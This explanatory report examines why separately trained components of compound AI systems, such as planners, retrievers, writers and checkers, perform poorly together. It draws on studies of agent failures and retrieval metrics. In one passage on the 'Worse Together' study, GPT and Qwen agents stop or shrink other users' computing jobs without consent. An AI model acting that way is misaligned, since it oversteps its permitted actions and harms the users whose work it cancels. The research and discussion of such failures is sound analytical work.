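# Why separately trained components of compound AI systems fail to work together

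## Compound AI systems and why their components are trained apart

A compound AI system does a task with several interacting components, at least one of which is a trained model. In a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, for example, a search engine supplies pages and a language model (a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next) uses them to write a reply. In Google's AlphaCode 2, which was built for programming contests, language models generate up to a million candidate programs for a problem, and other components run, group and score them until a few remain. Both examples come from *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), the Berkeley post that introduced the term.

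Definitions of compound AI systems differ in borderline cases. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, requires at least one AI model plus components that handle data in ways the model did not learn. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) builds its definition around large language models. The broader sense also includes older designs, such as a self-driving car in which one model estimates depth and another uses that estimate to help find pedestrians. Compound AI systems are also called "multi-agent systems" and "language model pipelines", among other names.

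Developers usually train the components of a compound AI system separately, each on its own data and towards its own goal, and then connect them. The combined system can perform much worse than the quality of its components would suggest.

### A research assistant as a graph

An imaginary research assistant has four components. A user asks it whether a certain supplement improves memory in older people. The planner breaks the question into search queries. The retriever searches a library of papers and returns the passages that best match each query. The writer composes an answer with citations, and the checker compares each sentence of that answer with the passages.

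On paper this is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The components are the points, or nodes, and an arrow runs from one component to another wherever the first passes something on:

question → planner → retriever → writer → checker → answer

The remaining arrows take the question directly to the writer and the passages to the checker, and return the system to the planner for another round if a draft is rejected. The interface between two components is whatever passes along the arrow between them, such as text, a ranked list, an image or a vector (a list of numbers that represents a piece of data). The retriever is upstream of the writer, and the writer is downstream of the retriever, because the writer takes in what the retriever produces. When the graph has a loop, every component is in some sense upstream of every other, so the two terms make most sense within a single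 round.

| Component | Takes in | Passes on | A typical local objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | the question | search queries | reproduce plans that experts wrote |
| Retriever | a query | a ranked list of passages | rank passages that people marked relevant near the top |
| Writer | the question and the passages | a draft with citations | produce answers that people prefer |
| Checker | the draft and the passages | approval, or a list of unsupported sentences | agree with human labels of supported and unsupported sentences |

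Real systems look much like this. AgentFlow, introduced in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has a planner, an executor that runs the tools, a verifier, and a generator that writes the final answer. The verifier outputs yes or no, and the loop repeats until the answer is yes or the system runs out of turns. In *StructAgent* (2026), which operates computers over long tasks, the planner passes on a subgoal, the actor passes on a record of what it did, and the verifier passes on a decision about what may enter the system's record of progress. One reason to make the verifier a separate component is that models have blind spots when they evaluate their own work, according to *SoK* (2026), an overview of retrieval systems directed by language models.

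*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines the graph formally. Component *i* computes Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ). Its input, Xᵢ, combines the outputs of all the components with an active arrow into it, and Θᵢ is everything a developer can adjust, from network weights to prompt wording. Arrows can switch on and off depending on the question, so an easy question may skip the retriever.

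The system objective is what the whole system is meant to achieve, which for the research assistant is a correct answer that the cited papers support. Lee and colleagues express it as the average of a score μ on the final answers. A component's local objective is whatever its own training rewards (see the last column of the table). Separate training picks each Θᵢ to do well on local objective *i*, without using μ. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) calls a difference between what the two objectives reward an "objective mismatch".

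### How developers train a component

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Later stages shape how it responds to requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides these stages into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

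In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with example responses and trains the model to imitate those responses token by token. A planner, for example, might learn from questions paired with plans that librarians wrote. The training rewards a plan for resembling the librarian's, whether or not a search based on it would find anything.

Preference training starts with people, or another model, marking the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization drops the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. These methods can be very effective. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues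 in which people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But people may like an answer that is false, so a writer trained this way has learned to please readers, which doesn't always mean writing what the passages support.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. GRPO, a widely used version described in *WildTrace* (2026), samples a group of answers to the same question and rates each one by subtracting the group's average score from its score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the right answers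 more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

All of this can happen with one model on its own. A developer can fine-tune the planner without having a retriever or choosing which writer will use the results.

### Why gradients stop at text and tools

Neural networks learn from gradients. The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program computes the gradient by going backwards from the error through each step of the calculation, which only works if each step's output changes smoothly with its input.

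Ideally, the error in the final answer would flow back through the writer and the retriever to the planner, which would then learn what kind of query leads to good answers. But the planner's output is text, and picking each token leaves no gradient to follow. The planner computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose "trial" has a probability of 0.61 and "study" 0.39, and a small change to a weight raises the first figure to 0.612. The planner almost always picks the same word as before, and nothing downstream changes. Occasionally the pick flips, and everything downstream changes abruptly.

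Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, locate this gap at every step where a model samples a token. Within a single language model, they find that some of the signal can still travel back around the gap, because later positions in the text draw directly on the network's internal state at earlier ones. Two models that exchange only text have no such connection. The problem is worse with a search engine, because its owner rarely gives outsiders access to its internals.

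Developers can sometimes pass gradients from one model to another. *DTO* (2026) uses a model that scores text to train a second model that rewrites stories. The scorer receives blends of word vectors, weighted by the rewriting model's probabilities, instead of the words that model chose. A blend changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so gradients run back through the scorer, which stays frozen (unchanged during training), and into the rewriting model. The method requires access to the internals of both models and a way to match their vocabularies.

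Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by a different route. If x is a component's output, p(x) the probability the component gives it and c(x) the score that the system ends up with, then

gradient of the average score = average of [c(x) × gradient of log p(x)]

The only gradient on the right-hand side is the component's own. Everything downstream contributes only a score, so it could be a search engine, a competitor's model or a person. The gradient estimate is noisy because a single score for a whole run doesn't show which word in which query made the difference, so training needs many runs to pick out the useful signal. Text and tools therefore rule out the most efficient way to train a system as a whole, but they still allow this one.

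### The practical reasons for training apart

Even where the mathematics allows joint training (training components on the result of the whole system), many other obstacles remain. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists obstacles encountered in practice with large machine-learning systems, some of which contain thousands of models.

The first reason components are trained apart is ownership. One of the models may belong to a cloud provider whose customers cannot change it. This is now normal for language models. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with working AI agents between April and November 2025. Of these teams, 17 relied on closed models from outside firms, and 14 did no fine-tuning. So most of these components had never been trained for their role in the system, let alone together with the other components.

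Models also change on different schedules. A model that tracks users' tastes may need an update every few hours, and nobody retrains a large language model that often. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed avoided fine-tuning because they would have to repeat it with each new release from the provider. Some kept old models running alongside new ones because the upgrade broke workflows built around the old model's behavior, which suggests that a better model does not always work well in an existing system.

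Joint training is also difficult because many systems can share one component. One image-recognition model may feed hundreds or thousands of downstream models. If each of them sent back a learning signal, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each signal. A single AI research assistant accounts for only a small share of the use of its underlying language model, so there is little justification for reshaping the model to suit it.

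Training the planner against the system objective also takes a lot of computation, because a developer has to run the whole system to score each change. Li and colleagues trained AgentFlow's planner on batches of 32 questions with 8 attempts at each, or 256 complete runs per batch, each with its own tool calls and verification. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, add that components have different kinds of adjustable settings. One component may have weights, another a prompt, and a third only a choice between two models, and no single training method handles all of them.

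### What modularity buys, and what it assumes

Separate training is not just a concession to circumstances. It lets a developer replace one component and leave the rest alone. Türkoğlu describes a small test by Lewis and colleagues, whose system answered questions about world leaders from an index of Wikipedia. With the 2016 index it was right about 70% of the leaders of 2016 and only 4% of those of 2018. Swapping the index changed the answers without any retraining of the model that wrote them. (Lewis and colleagues had trained that model together with part of the retriever, but had kept the index and its encoder fixed throughout, so the swap happened at a joint that training had left alone.)

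Components can also be reused, so one retriever can serve a dozen products. Testing is easier too. When the research assistant gives a bad answer, its developer can read the queries, the passages and the draft in turn and often find which step went wrong. Zaharia and colleagues also list control as a benefit. A retriever can withhold files that a user has no right to see, which is hard to guarantee once a model has been trained on them.

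An alternative is to train one model to plan, search and write. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a shift in that direction in *Beyond Pipelines* and cite OpenAI's Deep Research, a research agent built on a single trained model, as an early example. They consider pipelines modular and fairly easy to interpret, but rigid and brittle when something unforeseen happens.

The modular approach borrows from ordinary software the assumption that good components make a good system and that improving a component improves the system. In software this often holds, because a well-designed module has an explicit specification. A sorting routine has to return the list in order, and any faster routine that does so can replace it. Wu, Guo and colleagues point out that learned models have no such specification. Nobody has written down what counts as a "relevant" passage for this writer and this kind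 of question. The retriever has learned one notion of relevance from its training data, and the writer may work best with another.

AgentFlow, a system of four components built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 38.5% across six benchmarks when all four were frozen. Replacing the planner with the much stronger GPT-4o raised the average by 5.8 points. Li and colleagues then trained the small planner outside the running system, using supervised fine-tuning to imitate GPT-4o's plans, and the average fell by 19 points. When they instead trained it inside the system with reinforcement learning, keeping the other three components frozen, the average rose by 17.2 points over the original.

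Li and colleagues blame the collapse on imitation itself, which rewards the planner for producing the right tokens rather than solving the task and gives it no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. This explanation seems plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the system's scores alone. A small model may also be poor at imitating a large one, in which case the planner would be bad by any standard, not just badly matched to its partners.

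## Coordination failures, component errors and capability gaps

AgentFlow's imitation-trained planner needs replacing or retraining if the planner itself was bad, but if it was only badly matched to the components around it, improving that match may be enough.

A component error is a mistake that the component's own test would reveal. Suppose the research assistant's checker approves a sentence that contradicts the passage it cites. If the checker's test set contains sentences like that, testing the checker alone would show the weakness.

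A component has a capability gap when it lacks an ability that its task or input requires. For example, the retriever might return tables of trial results to a writer that cannot read tables. The writer's own test contains only prose, so it would not reveal the problem.

A coordination failure is a loss in performance that the same components could avoid if they were better fitted to one another. For example, a planner might write long, natural-language questions for a retriever that works best with a few keywords, so the retriever misses relevant passages. Both components do well on their own tests, and a one-line instruction telling the planner to write keywords would recover those passages.

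"The same components" needs a limit, because enough retraining turns a component into a different one. Tuning counts as fitting here if it suits a component to its partners without making it better at its job in general. Let S(c, p) be the system's score with components c and arrangement p, where p covers prompts, formats, the order of turns and any partner-specific tuning. Then

coordination loss = highest S(c, p′) over all arrangements p′ − S(c, p)

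Nobody can try every arrangement, so any measured loss is a lower bound, and failing to find a better arrangement doesn't show that none exists.

### The substitution test

The definitions suggest testing two changes separately. The developer first replaces a component with a stronger one and changes nothing else. If this fixes the fault, it was a component error or a capability gap, and the original component's own test shows which. The developer then restores the original component and changes only how the components work together, for example by tuning them to each other or improving the protocol (the rules for who sends what to whom, and when). If that fixes the fault, it was a coordination failure.

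Often no stronger component is available, but people can correct a component's output instead. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) tested this on an image-captioning system in which a detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks one. Human judges found 57.8% of 1,000 captions satisfactory. Online workers then corrected the output of individual components, and the researchers fed the corrections back into the system. Correcting the detector's output improved the system by 18%, the language model's by 3% and the reranker's by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The method only works where people can read what the components pass to each other, so it would be little use between components that exchange vectors.

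Most pairs in *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for pairs of planners and executors, scored around 65% or more. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, the score was only about 30%, and replacing the executor with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not help. This suggests the planner was the problem, but it doesn't rule out a coordination failure, since a different plan format might have helped the same two models.

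Much diagnosis relies on reading logs instead of running the experiment. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Who&When dataset of agent failures, define a decisive error as a step whose correction would turn failure into success, which is a substitution test on a single step. But as *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out, the human annotators and language models that judged these failures worked from logs, without rerunning anything. On hand-built systems, one automated method picked the right step only 12.28% of the time.

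Other methods do intervene. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the same model and measures how the distribution of final outcomes shifts. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents, varies the model, instructions and tools independently where it can, and labels the cases this does not resolve "multi-cause".

### When both remedies work

AgentVerse, a system that assembles a team of language-model agents for each task, first asks a model to specify a fixed number of agents in a strict format. *MASLab* (2025) reports that with Qwen-2.5-14B in that role, badly formatted replies made up about 22% of the system's errors on one set of difficult science questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. A stronger model would probably follow the format, but a simpler format or a more lenient parser would probably also prevent many of these failures without changing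 the model.

By the definitions above, this fault is both a coordination failure, because the same components could avoid it, and a capability gap, because the present format requires something the model can't reliably do. Testing whether the two remedies recover the same loss takes four runs and seems more useful than arguing over which cause is "real".

Suppose a system scores 60, a stronger component alone raises the score to 75, and a better protocol alone raises it to 74. If both changes together raise it to 76, they mostly fix the same fault, and the developer can choose the cheaper one. If they raise it to 89, the gains of 15 and 14 add up, so the system had two separate faults.

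Nushi and colleagues warn that when two consecutive components are entangled (the best version of one depends on how the other behaves), correcting only one may achieve nothing, while correcting both helps a great deal. This complicates methods that divide blame among components. *SETA* (2026), for instance, counts each component's deviations over many runs and converts the counts into shares of the system's failures. The shares can help a developer decide where to look first, but they don't represent faults that arise from how two components interact.

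### Plain compounding

A long chain can fail often with no coordination failure at all. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, all ten succeed together with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Every component performs as well as it did when tested alone, and fitting the components to each other would change nothing. The developer needs more reliable steps, fewer steps, or an extra component that catches mistakes. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time.

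The 60% figure assumes that the steps fail independently. The chain would succeed 95% of the time if all ten steps failed on the same 5% of tasks, but only 50% of the time if no two steps failed on the same task. So a developer who knows only each step's success rate cannot tell whether an overall result of 55% or 90% reflects good or bad coordination.

Steps in real systems are rarely independent. *OrchestraBench* (2026) injected faults into a chain of arithmetic steps run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed, the model calculated the result itself and the chain recovered every time. When the fault was misleading material in the model's context (its input text), the error reached every later stage, the final answer was never right, and retrying reproduced the error.

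A fairer baseline multiplies each step's success rate given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose ten steps that each score 95% on their own tests finish only 40% of tasks when run together. Their average conditional success rate is then 0.40^(1/10), or about 91%, roughly four percentage points below their test scores. The components may work together poorly, or their inputs in the system may be harder than those in their tests. Distinguishing these explanations still requires the substitution test.

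### Why the best components may not make the best pair

In this invented example, a developer has two planners and two executors and measures the system's score with every combination.

| | Executor X | Executor Y | Planner's average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Planner B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| Executor's average | 70 | 62.5 | |

Planner B has a better average than planner A, and executor X has a better average than executor Y. A developer who chooses each component by its average therefore pairs B with X, which scores 60. A and X would have scored 80, and even B and Y would have scored 75.

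The interaction term measures how far the value of one component depends on the other. Executor X beats Y by 30 points when A plans and loses by 15 when B plans, so

interaction = (80 − 50) − (60 − 75) = 45

If the interaction were zero, X's advantage over Y would be the same whichever planner was used, and choosing components by their average scores would be safe. Here, adding the average effects of B and X predicts a score of 71.25. The actual score is 11.25 lower, a quarter of the interaction term.

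A nonzero interaction doesn't by itself show a mismatch, because compounding also produces one. Suppose one planner succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, two executors have the same rates, and the system succeeds only when both components do. If their failures are independent, the four pairs succeed 81%, 45%, 45% and 25% of the time. The interaction is 16 percentage points (81 − 45 − 45 + 25), even though no pair is mismatched. But the better executor is still better with both planners, so independent compounding can't explain the reversed ranking in the table above.

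A reversal also does not identify the cause. B may write brief plans that Y fills in sensibly but X follows to the letter. If B can write fuller plans when asked, its low score with X is a coordination failure. If B's plans instead call for a skill that X lacks, the low score is due to a capability gap.

Reversals seem uncommon among general-purpose language models that exchange plans in ordinary prose. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a plan for a programming problem and another write the code. They tested every pairing within each of five groups of models on two benchmarks. In nine of the ten resulting comparisons, the same planner was best for every coder. Using one model for both jobs gave no systematic advantage. In 27 of 44 mixed pairs, the coder did at least as well as it did with its own plans.

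Further tests with larger planners showed a small reversal. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B solved 50.10% of problems with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.67% with plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Gemma-3-4B did slightly better with DeepSeek's plans, at 28.00% against 26.10%. Because the two differences run in opposite directions, the interaction is 7.43 + 1.90 = 9.33 points. Gemma's difference amounts to about three problems out of 175, so it could be chance, although it was in the same direction on the other benchmark. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did much better with GPT's plans (44.76% against 38.10%). The reversal disappeared with this stronger coder from the same family, which hints at a capability gap in the smaller model.

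These results are encouraging for modular design, but they come from broadly trained models that all read the interface well. A planner trained narrowly and on its own, like AgentFlow's, may be much less interchangeable.

### What the MAST study counted

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a widely used count of failures in systems of several language-model agents. Its taxonomy, MAST, sorts failures into 14 modes in three groups. A language model used MAST to label 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven software frameworks. Its agreement with human labels was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Human annotators agreed with each other at 0.88, but that figure comes from only 15 traces.

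System design accounts for about 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and verification for 23.5%. An earlier version of the study, based on about 200 traces, gave shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and some papers still cite those figures, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The group names only partly match the definitions above. A design fault, such as a missing check or a vague instruction, may do just as much harm when one model does the whole job. The last column below is this report's interpretation of each mode, not a finding by Cemri and colleagues.

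| Group | Failure mode | Share | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---:|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% | component error, or design fault if they were vague |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% | component error |
| | Repeats steps | 15.7% | component error or design fault |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | capability gap or design fault |
| | Does not know when to stop | 12.4% | design fault, sometimes coordination failure |
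| Between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | unclear |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | coordination failure |
| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% | unclear |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% | coordination failure |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | coordination failure |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | component error |
| Verification | Ends too early | 6.2% | design fault, sometimes coordination failure |
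| | Checks little or nothing | 8.2% | design fault |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | component error or capability gap |

Only three failure modes look like coordination failures from their descriptions alone, and together they make up 9.5% of the total. Adding restarted conversations and the two modes about stopping raises the figure to about 30%. The largest mode in the "between agents" group involves a single agent acting against its own reasoning. The group's 32.3% share is therefore a poor estimate of how often coordination fails, and it could be too high or too low.

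Labels can't establish whether a failure is a coordination failure, because the definition depends on what would have fixed it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes may interact.

Cemri and colleagues tested some fixes on ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as programmer and reviewer. With the same underlying model throughout, ChatDev completed 25.0% of a set of programming tasks originally, 34.4% with better prompts and 40.6% with a new arrangement of the agents. The set was small (the percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 of 32 tasks), but the gains suggest that some of the original failures came from the arrangement. A stronger model also reduced most of the failure modes, so this is another case in which both remedies work. Measuring how far their effects overlap would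 require runs that combine them.

### Coordination failure and conflict of interest

Agents can also do badly together because they have different objectives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls this conflict, and uses "miscoordination" for cases where agents have the same objectives but fall short of the best they could achieve.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give an example with two self-driving cars. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the seafront road 2, with a penalty of up to 3 for sharing a road. If both take the motorway, each still gets at least 3, so neither gains by switching. But if one did, the average payoff would rise from at most 3.5 to 4. This holds even if the cars drive flawlessly and know each other's plans exactly. A protocol could raise the average only by making one car worse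 off, so the cars have a conflict of interest.

Most compound AI systems have one developer and serve one user at a time, so conflicts of this kind are less of a concern. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as working together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but having trouble when they interact as peers with their own goals.

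*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different users. In four simulated environments, the users share a budget of computing tokens, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code before a release. Either a single coordinator agent serves all the users, or each user has a separate agent. The study uses requests that current models can handle individually, so that any gap in performance would reflect coordination rather than competence.

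With Claude Opus 5 and the token budget, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. The gap was smaller in the merge queue, where the coordinator achieved 92% and a team with messages achieved 81%. Part of the gap resembles a collaboration tax (the performance lost by dividing information between models), but the agents also had different goals, so the raw gap reflects both coordination failure and conflict of interest.

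Seeing which remedy works helps to tell these failures apart. In the group orders and bookings, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of runs, but had it in context at the decisive moment in only 47–67%. The researchers then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and reran the Opus 5 cases that had failed. The request was honored in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. The models and the users' wishes had not changed, so the 27-point difference is due to coordination failures by the definition above.

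Other remedies are harder to interpret. For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to get the most total value from the budget. With four and eight users, teams whose leads were also told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator. But those instructions gave the team a common goal it had lacked, so the improvement may come from better coordination, from overriding a conflict, or from both.

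In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Every set of instructions tested included a rule against giving urgent patients anything but a same-day visit, and all the sets worked about equally well for Opus 5. Such a rule corrects how each agent treats its own patient, which looks more like fixing a design fault than improving how well the agents work together.

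Conflict over the token budget also led GPT and Qwen agents to stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it, but the users whose jobs were stopped were worse off.

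## When a component's training goal differs from the system's goal

In a system with one user, components can't favor one user over another, but each still has its own training goal. In the research assistant, for example, the retriever learned to match relevance labels, and the writer learned to produce answers that people prefer.

Training optimizes each component for its local objective, but the system objective is not a sum of the local objectives. So combining the best version of each component, found separately, doesn't necessarily produce the best system, although it may by luck.

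"Not a sum" is slightly too broad. Let Lᵢ be component *i*'s score on its own objective and J the system's average score. Separate training is harmless whenever

J = F(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

for some function F that rises whenever any one of the local scores rises. A sum has this property, but so does a product of success rates. In a chain of independent steps, making any step more reliable always improves the chain, so training the steps apart does no damage.

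Problems arise when the system objective J depends on something that no local score measures, typically a relation between several outputs. The local objective may then give equal scores to two versions of a component that affect the system very differently, or give the worse version a higher score. The same problem occurs in model-based reinforcement learning, where one component predicts the world and another plans with the predictions.

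A developer can also try to choose local objectives that rise and fall with J. In Optimas, Wu and colleagues keep each component's reward aligned with the system's result and improve the components one at a time. They beat strong baselines on five real-world tasks. But these components no longer count as separately trained, because their rewards reflect how the whole system performs.

### Three pictures of a cat

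Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, give an example of a component meeting its own goal whether or not the system meets its goal. They asked GPT-4 for three pictures of a cat getting angrier, and GPT-4 wrote three captions for the image generator DALL-E. One set of captions described a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat. Another set described a slightly annoyed cat, an angry cat and a furious cat. Every picture matched its caption, but only the second series showed a clear rise in anger.

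(The captions also differed in other ways. The first set asked for realistic pictures and the second for cartoons, so the words for anger may not be what made the difference.)

DALL-E draws each picture from its own caption, without the other two. A caption such as "very angry" fits a range of pictures. If the ranges for two captions overlap, the two pictures can look equally angry even though each matches its caption.

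No score that rates pictures one at a time and adds up the ratings can separate the rising series from the rest. Suppose anger has levels from 1 to 4, and a series should score 1 if anger rises at every step and 0 otherwise. The series (1, 2, 4), (2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4) should all score 1, and (2, 2, 4) should score 0. Now compare two pairs of series:

- (1, 2, 4) and (2, 3, 4), which should total 2
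- (1, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 4), which should total 1

Both pairs contain the same pictures in the same positions: a 1 and a 2 in first place, a 2 and a 3 in second, and two 4s in third. Any sum of single-picture ratings therefore gives both pairs the same total, which is wrong for at least one of them.

A developer could get around this by setting a target level of anger for each position, such as 2, 3 and 4, and grading each picture on how close it comes. Pictures that hit their targets would form a rising series. But this grader would mark down (1, 2, 3), which is just as good. The two models would also need a shared scale of anger, and giving them one is already a way of fitting them to each other.

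Wang and colleagues instead score the series as a whole. A separate model rates each picture from 0 to 1 on an attribute such as brightness or coldness. If the ratings are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the series scores

(a₃ − a₁) − |a₂ − (a₁ + a₃)/2|

This favors a large rise in ratings, with the middle picture's rating halfway between the other two. Ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 score 0.6, and the same three pictures in reverse order score −0.6.

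When Llama-3-8B wrote the captions and a Stable Diffusion model drew the pictures, only 32% of the three-picture series came out in the right order, compared with about 17% expected from random ordering. Generating four series for each request and keeping the one with the best series score raised the figure to 67% without retraining. Training both models on whole series, with a method called SysDPO, raised it to 73%. The two models could therefore often produce a good series, but nothing in their earlier training had favored good series over bad ones.

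Grading the captions directly would not solve this. People can say which finished series they prefer, but the value of a set of captions depends on the images this particular generator produces from them.

The loss seems smaller when the components' training goals nearly match the system's goal. In a second experiment, one small language model drafted an answer and another revised it. A GPT-4-based judge preferred the pair's answers to those of the untrained pair 57.3% of the time after separate preference training, and 66.4% of the time after joint training. Separate training still helped because both models had been learning to write good answers, which was almost exactly the system's goal.

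### Relevance and usefulness in retrieval

In retrieval, a component's training goal can reward the wrong output. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to 1971, when William Cooper distinguished relevance (whether a document is about the subject of the query) from utility (whether it helps the person who asked). Relevance became the usual training target because it is much easier to label, and the classic approach ranks documents by estimating separately how likely each one is to be relevant. But a document's usefulness also depends on which other documents are retrieved with it and, now that language models read the results, on which model reads them.

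The usual score for a ranked list is NDCG, or normalized discounted cumulative gain. People first grade each passage's relevance, say from 0 to 3. A passage with grade *rel* at position *i* then contributes

(2^rel − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

so a passage counts for less the further down the list it appears. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible list gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks the research assistant whether a supplement improves memory and whether it is safe with blood thinners. The writer has room for two of these three passages:

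| Passage | Content | Relevance grade |
|---|---|---:|
| A | A trial in which the supplement improved memory | 3 |
| B | A press summary of the same trial | 3 |
| C | A short warning about blood thinners | 2 |

Choosing A and B gives 7 + 7/1.585 = 11.42, the highest possible total, so the NDCG is 1. Choosing A and C gives 7 + 3/1.585 = 8.89, for an NDCG of 0.78. A retriever that has learned perfectly to maximize NDCG will therefore choose A and B, even though the writer can answer only half of the question from that pair and all of it from A and C.

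A better local objective can fix this fault. Coverage scores measure how many of the separate facts needed for a good answer appear in the retrieved set. *CoverageBench* (2026) explains that one such score, α-nDCG, gives less credit for content that a higher-ranked passage already covers. If each passage above supplies one fact and a repeated fact earns half credit, the right pair, A and C, totals 1.63, while A and B total 1.32.

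There is some evidence that this matters in practice. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a different study with the same main title, compared retrieval scores with the completeness of the answers that language models then wrote. Coverage scores consistently tracked completeness better than relevance scores did. On complex requests in the NeuCLIR24 collection, relevance-based NDCG had almost no correlation with completeness.

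Other methods choose the whole set of passages at once. *From Ranking to Selection* (2025) trains a language model to pick the smallest group of passages that together support an answer, and reports the clearest gains on questions that require several linked facts. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) uses a prompt in which each selected passage must meet a requirement the others don't. None of these methods requires training the retriever and the writer together.

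### Ranking quality and answer quality

*Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well NDCG predicts answer quality. The study used 2,724 questions that people had typed into Google, retrieved five candidate passages for each, and varied only how the system ordered or filtered those passages. Qwen2.5-7B wrote every answer.

Their own method, information gain pruning, selects passages by how much they reduce the writer's uncertainty. The writer first answers the question with no passage, and then once with each candidate. At each token, the method measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the likeliest next tokens, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (evenly spread), and it averages this over the answer. A passage's information gain is

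uncertainty without the passage − uncertainty with it

The method sorts the passages by gain and discards any whose gain is below a threshold. For example, if uncertainty drops from 0.30 to 0.12, the gain is 0.18, which is well above a threshold of 0.05.

The table gives the averages that Song and colleagues report. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer.

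| Method | NDCG, one passage | Answer F1, one passage | NDCG, five passages | Answer F1, five passages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| BGE (relevance model) | 0.090 | 0.217 | 0.100 | 0.231 |
| Cross-encoder (relevance model) | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Yes/no relevance prompt | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.083 | 0.231 |
| Query likelihood | 0.059 | 0.190 | 0.085 | 0.233 |
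| Pruning, threshold 0 | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
| Pruning, threshold 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Between the rankings of these seven methods by NDCG and by F1, it is about 0.11 with one passage and −0.54 with five. Song and colleagues conclude that better relevance ranking does not reliably lead to better answers.

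The results support a narrower conclusion. Without the two pruning rows, the one-passage correlation is 0.9, so better ranking went with better answers among methods that always supplied a passage. With five passages the correlation is −0.3, but these methods had only five candidates, so they all gave the writer the same passages in different orders, and their F1 scores differ by less than 0.004. NDCG is also very low throughout, which suggests that the passages labeled relevant were rarely among the candidates.

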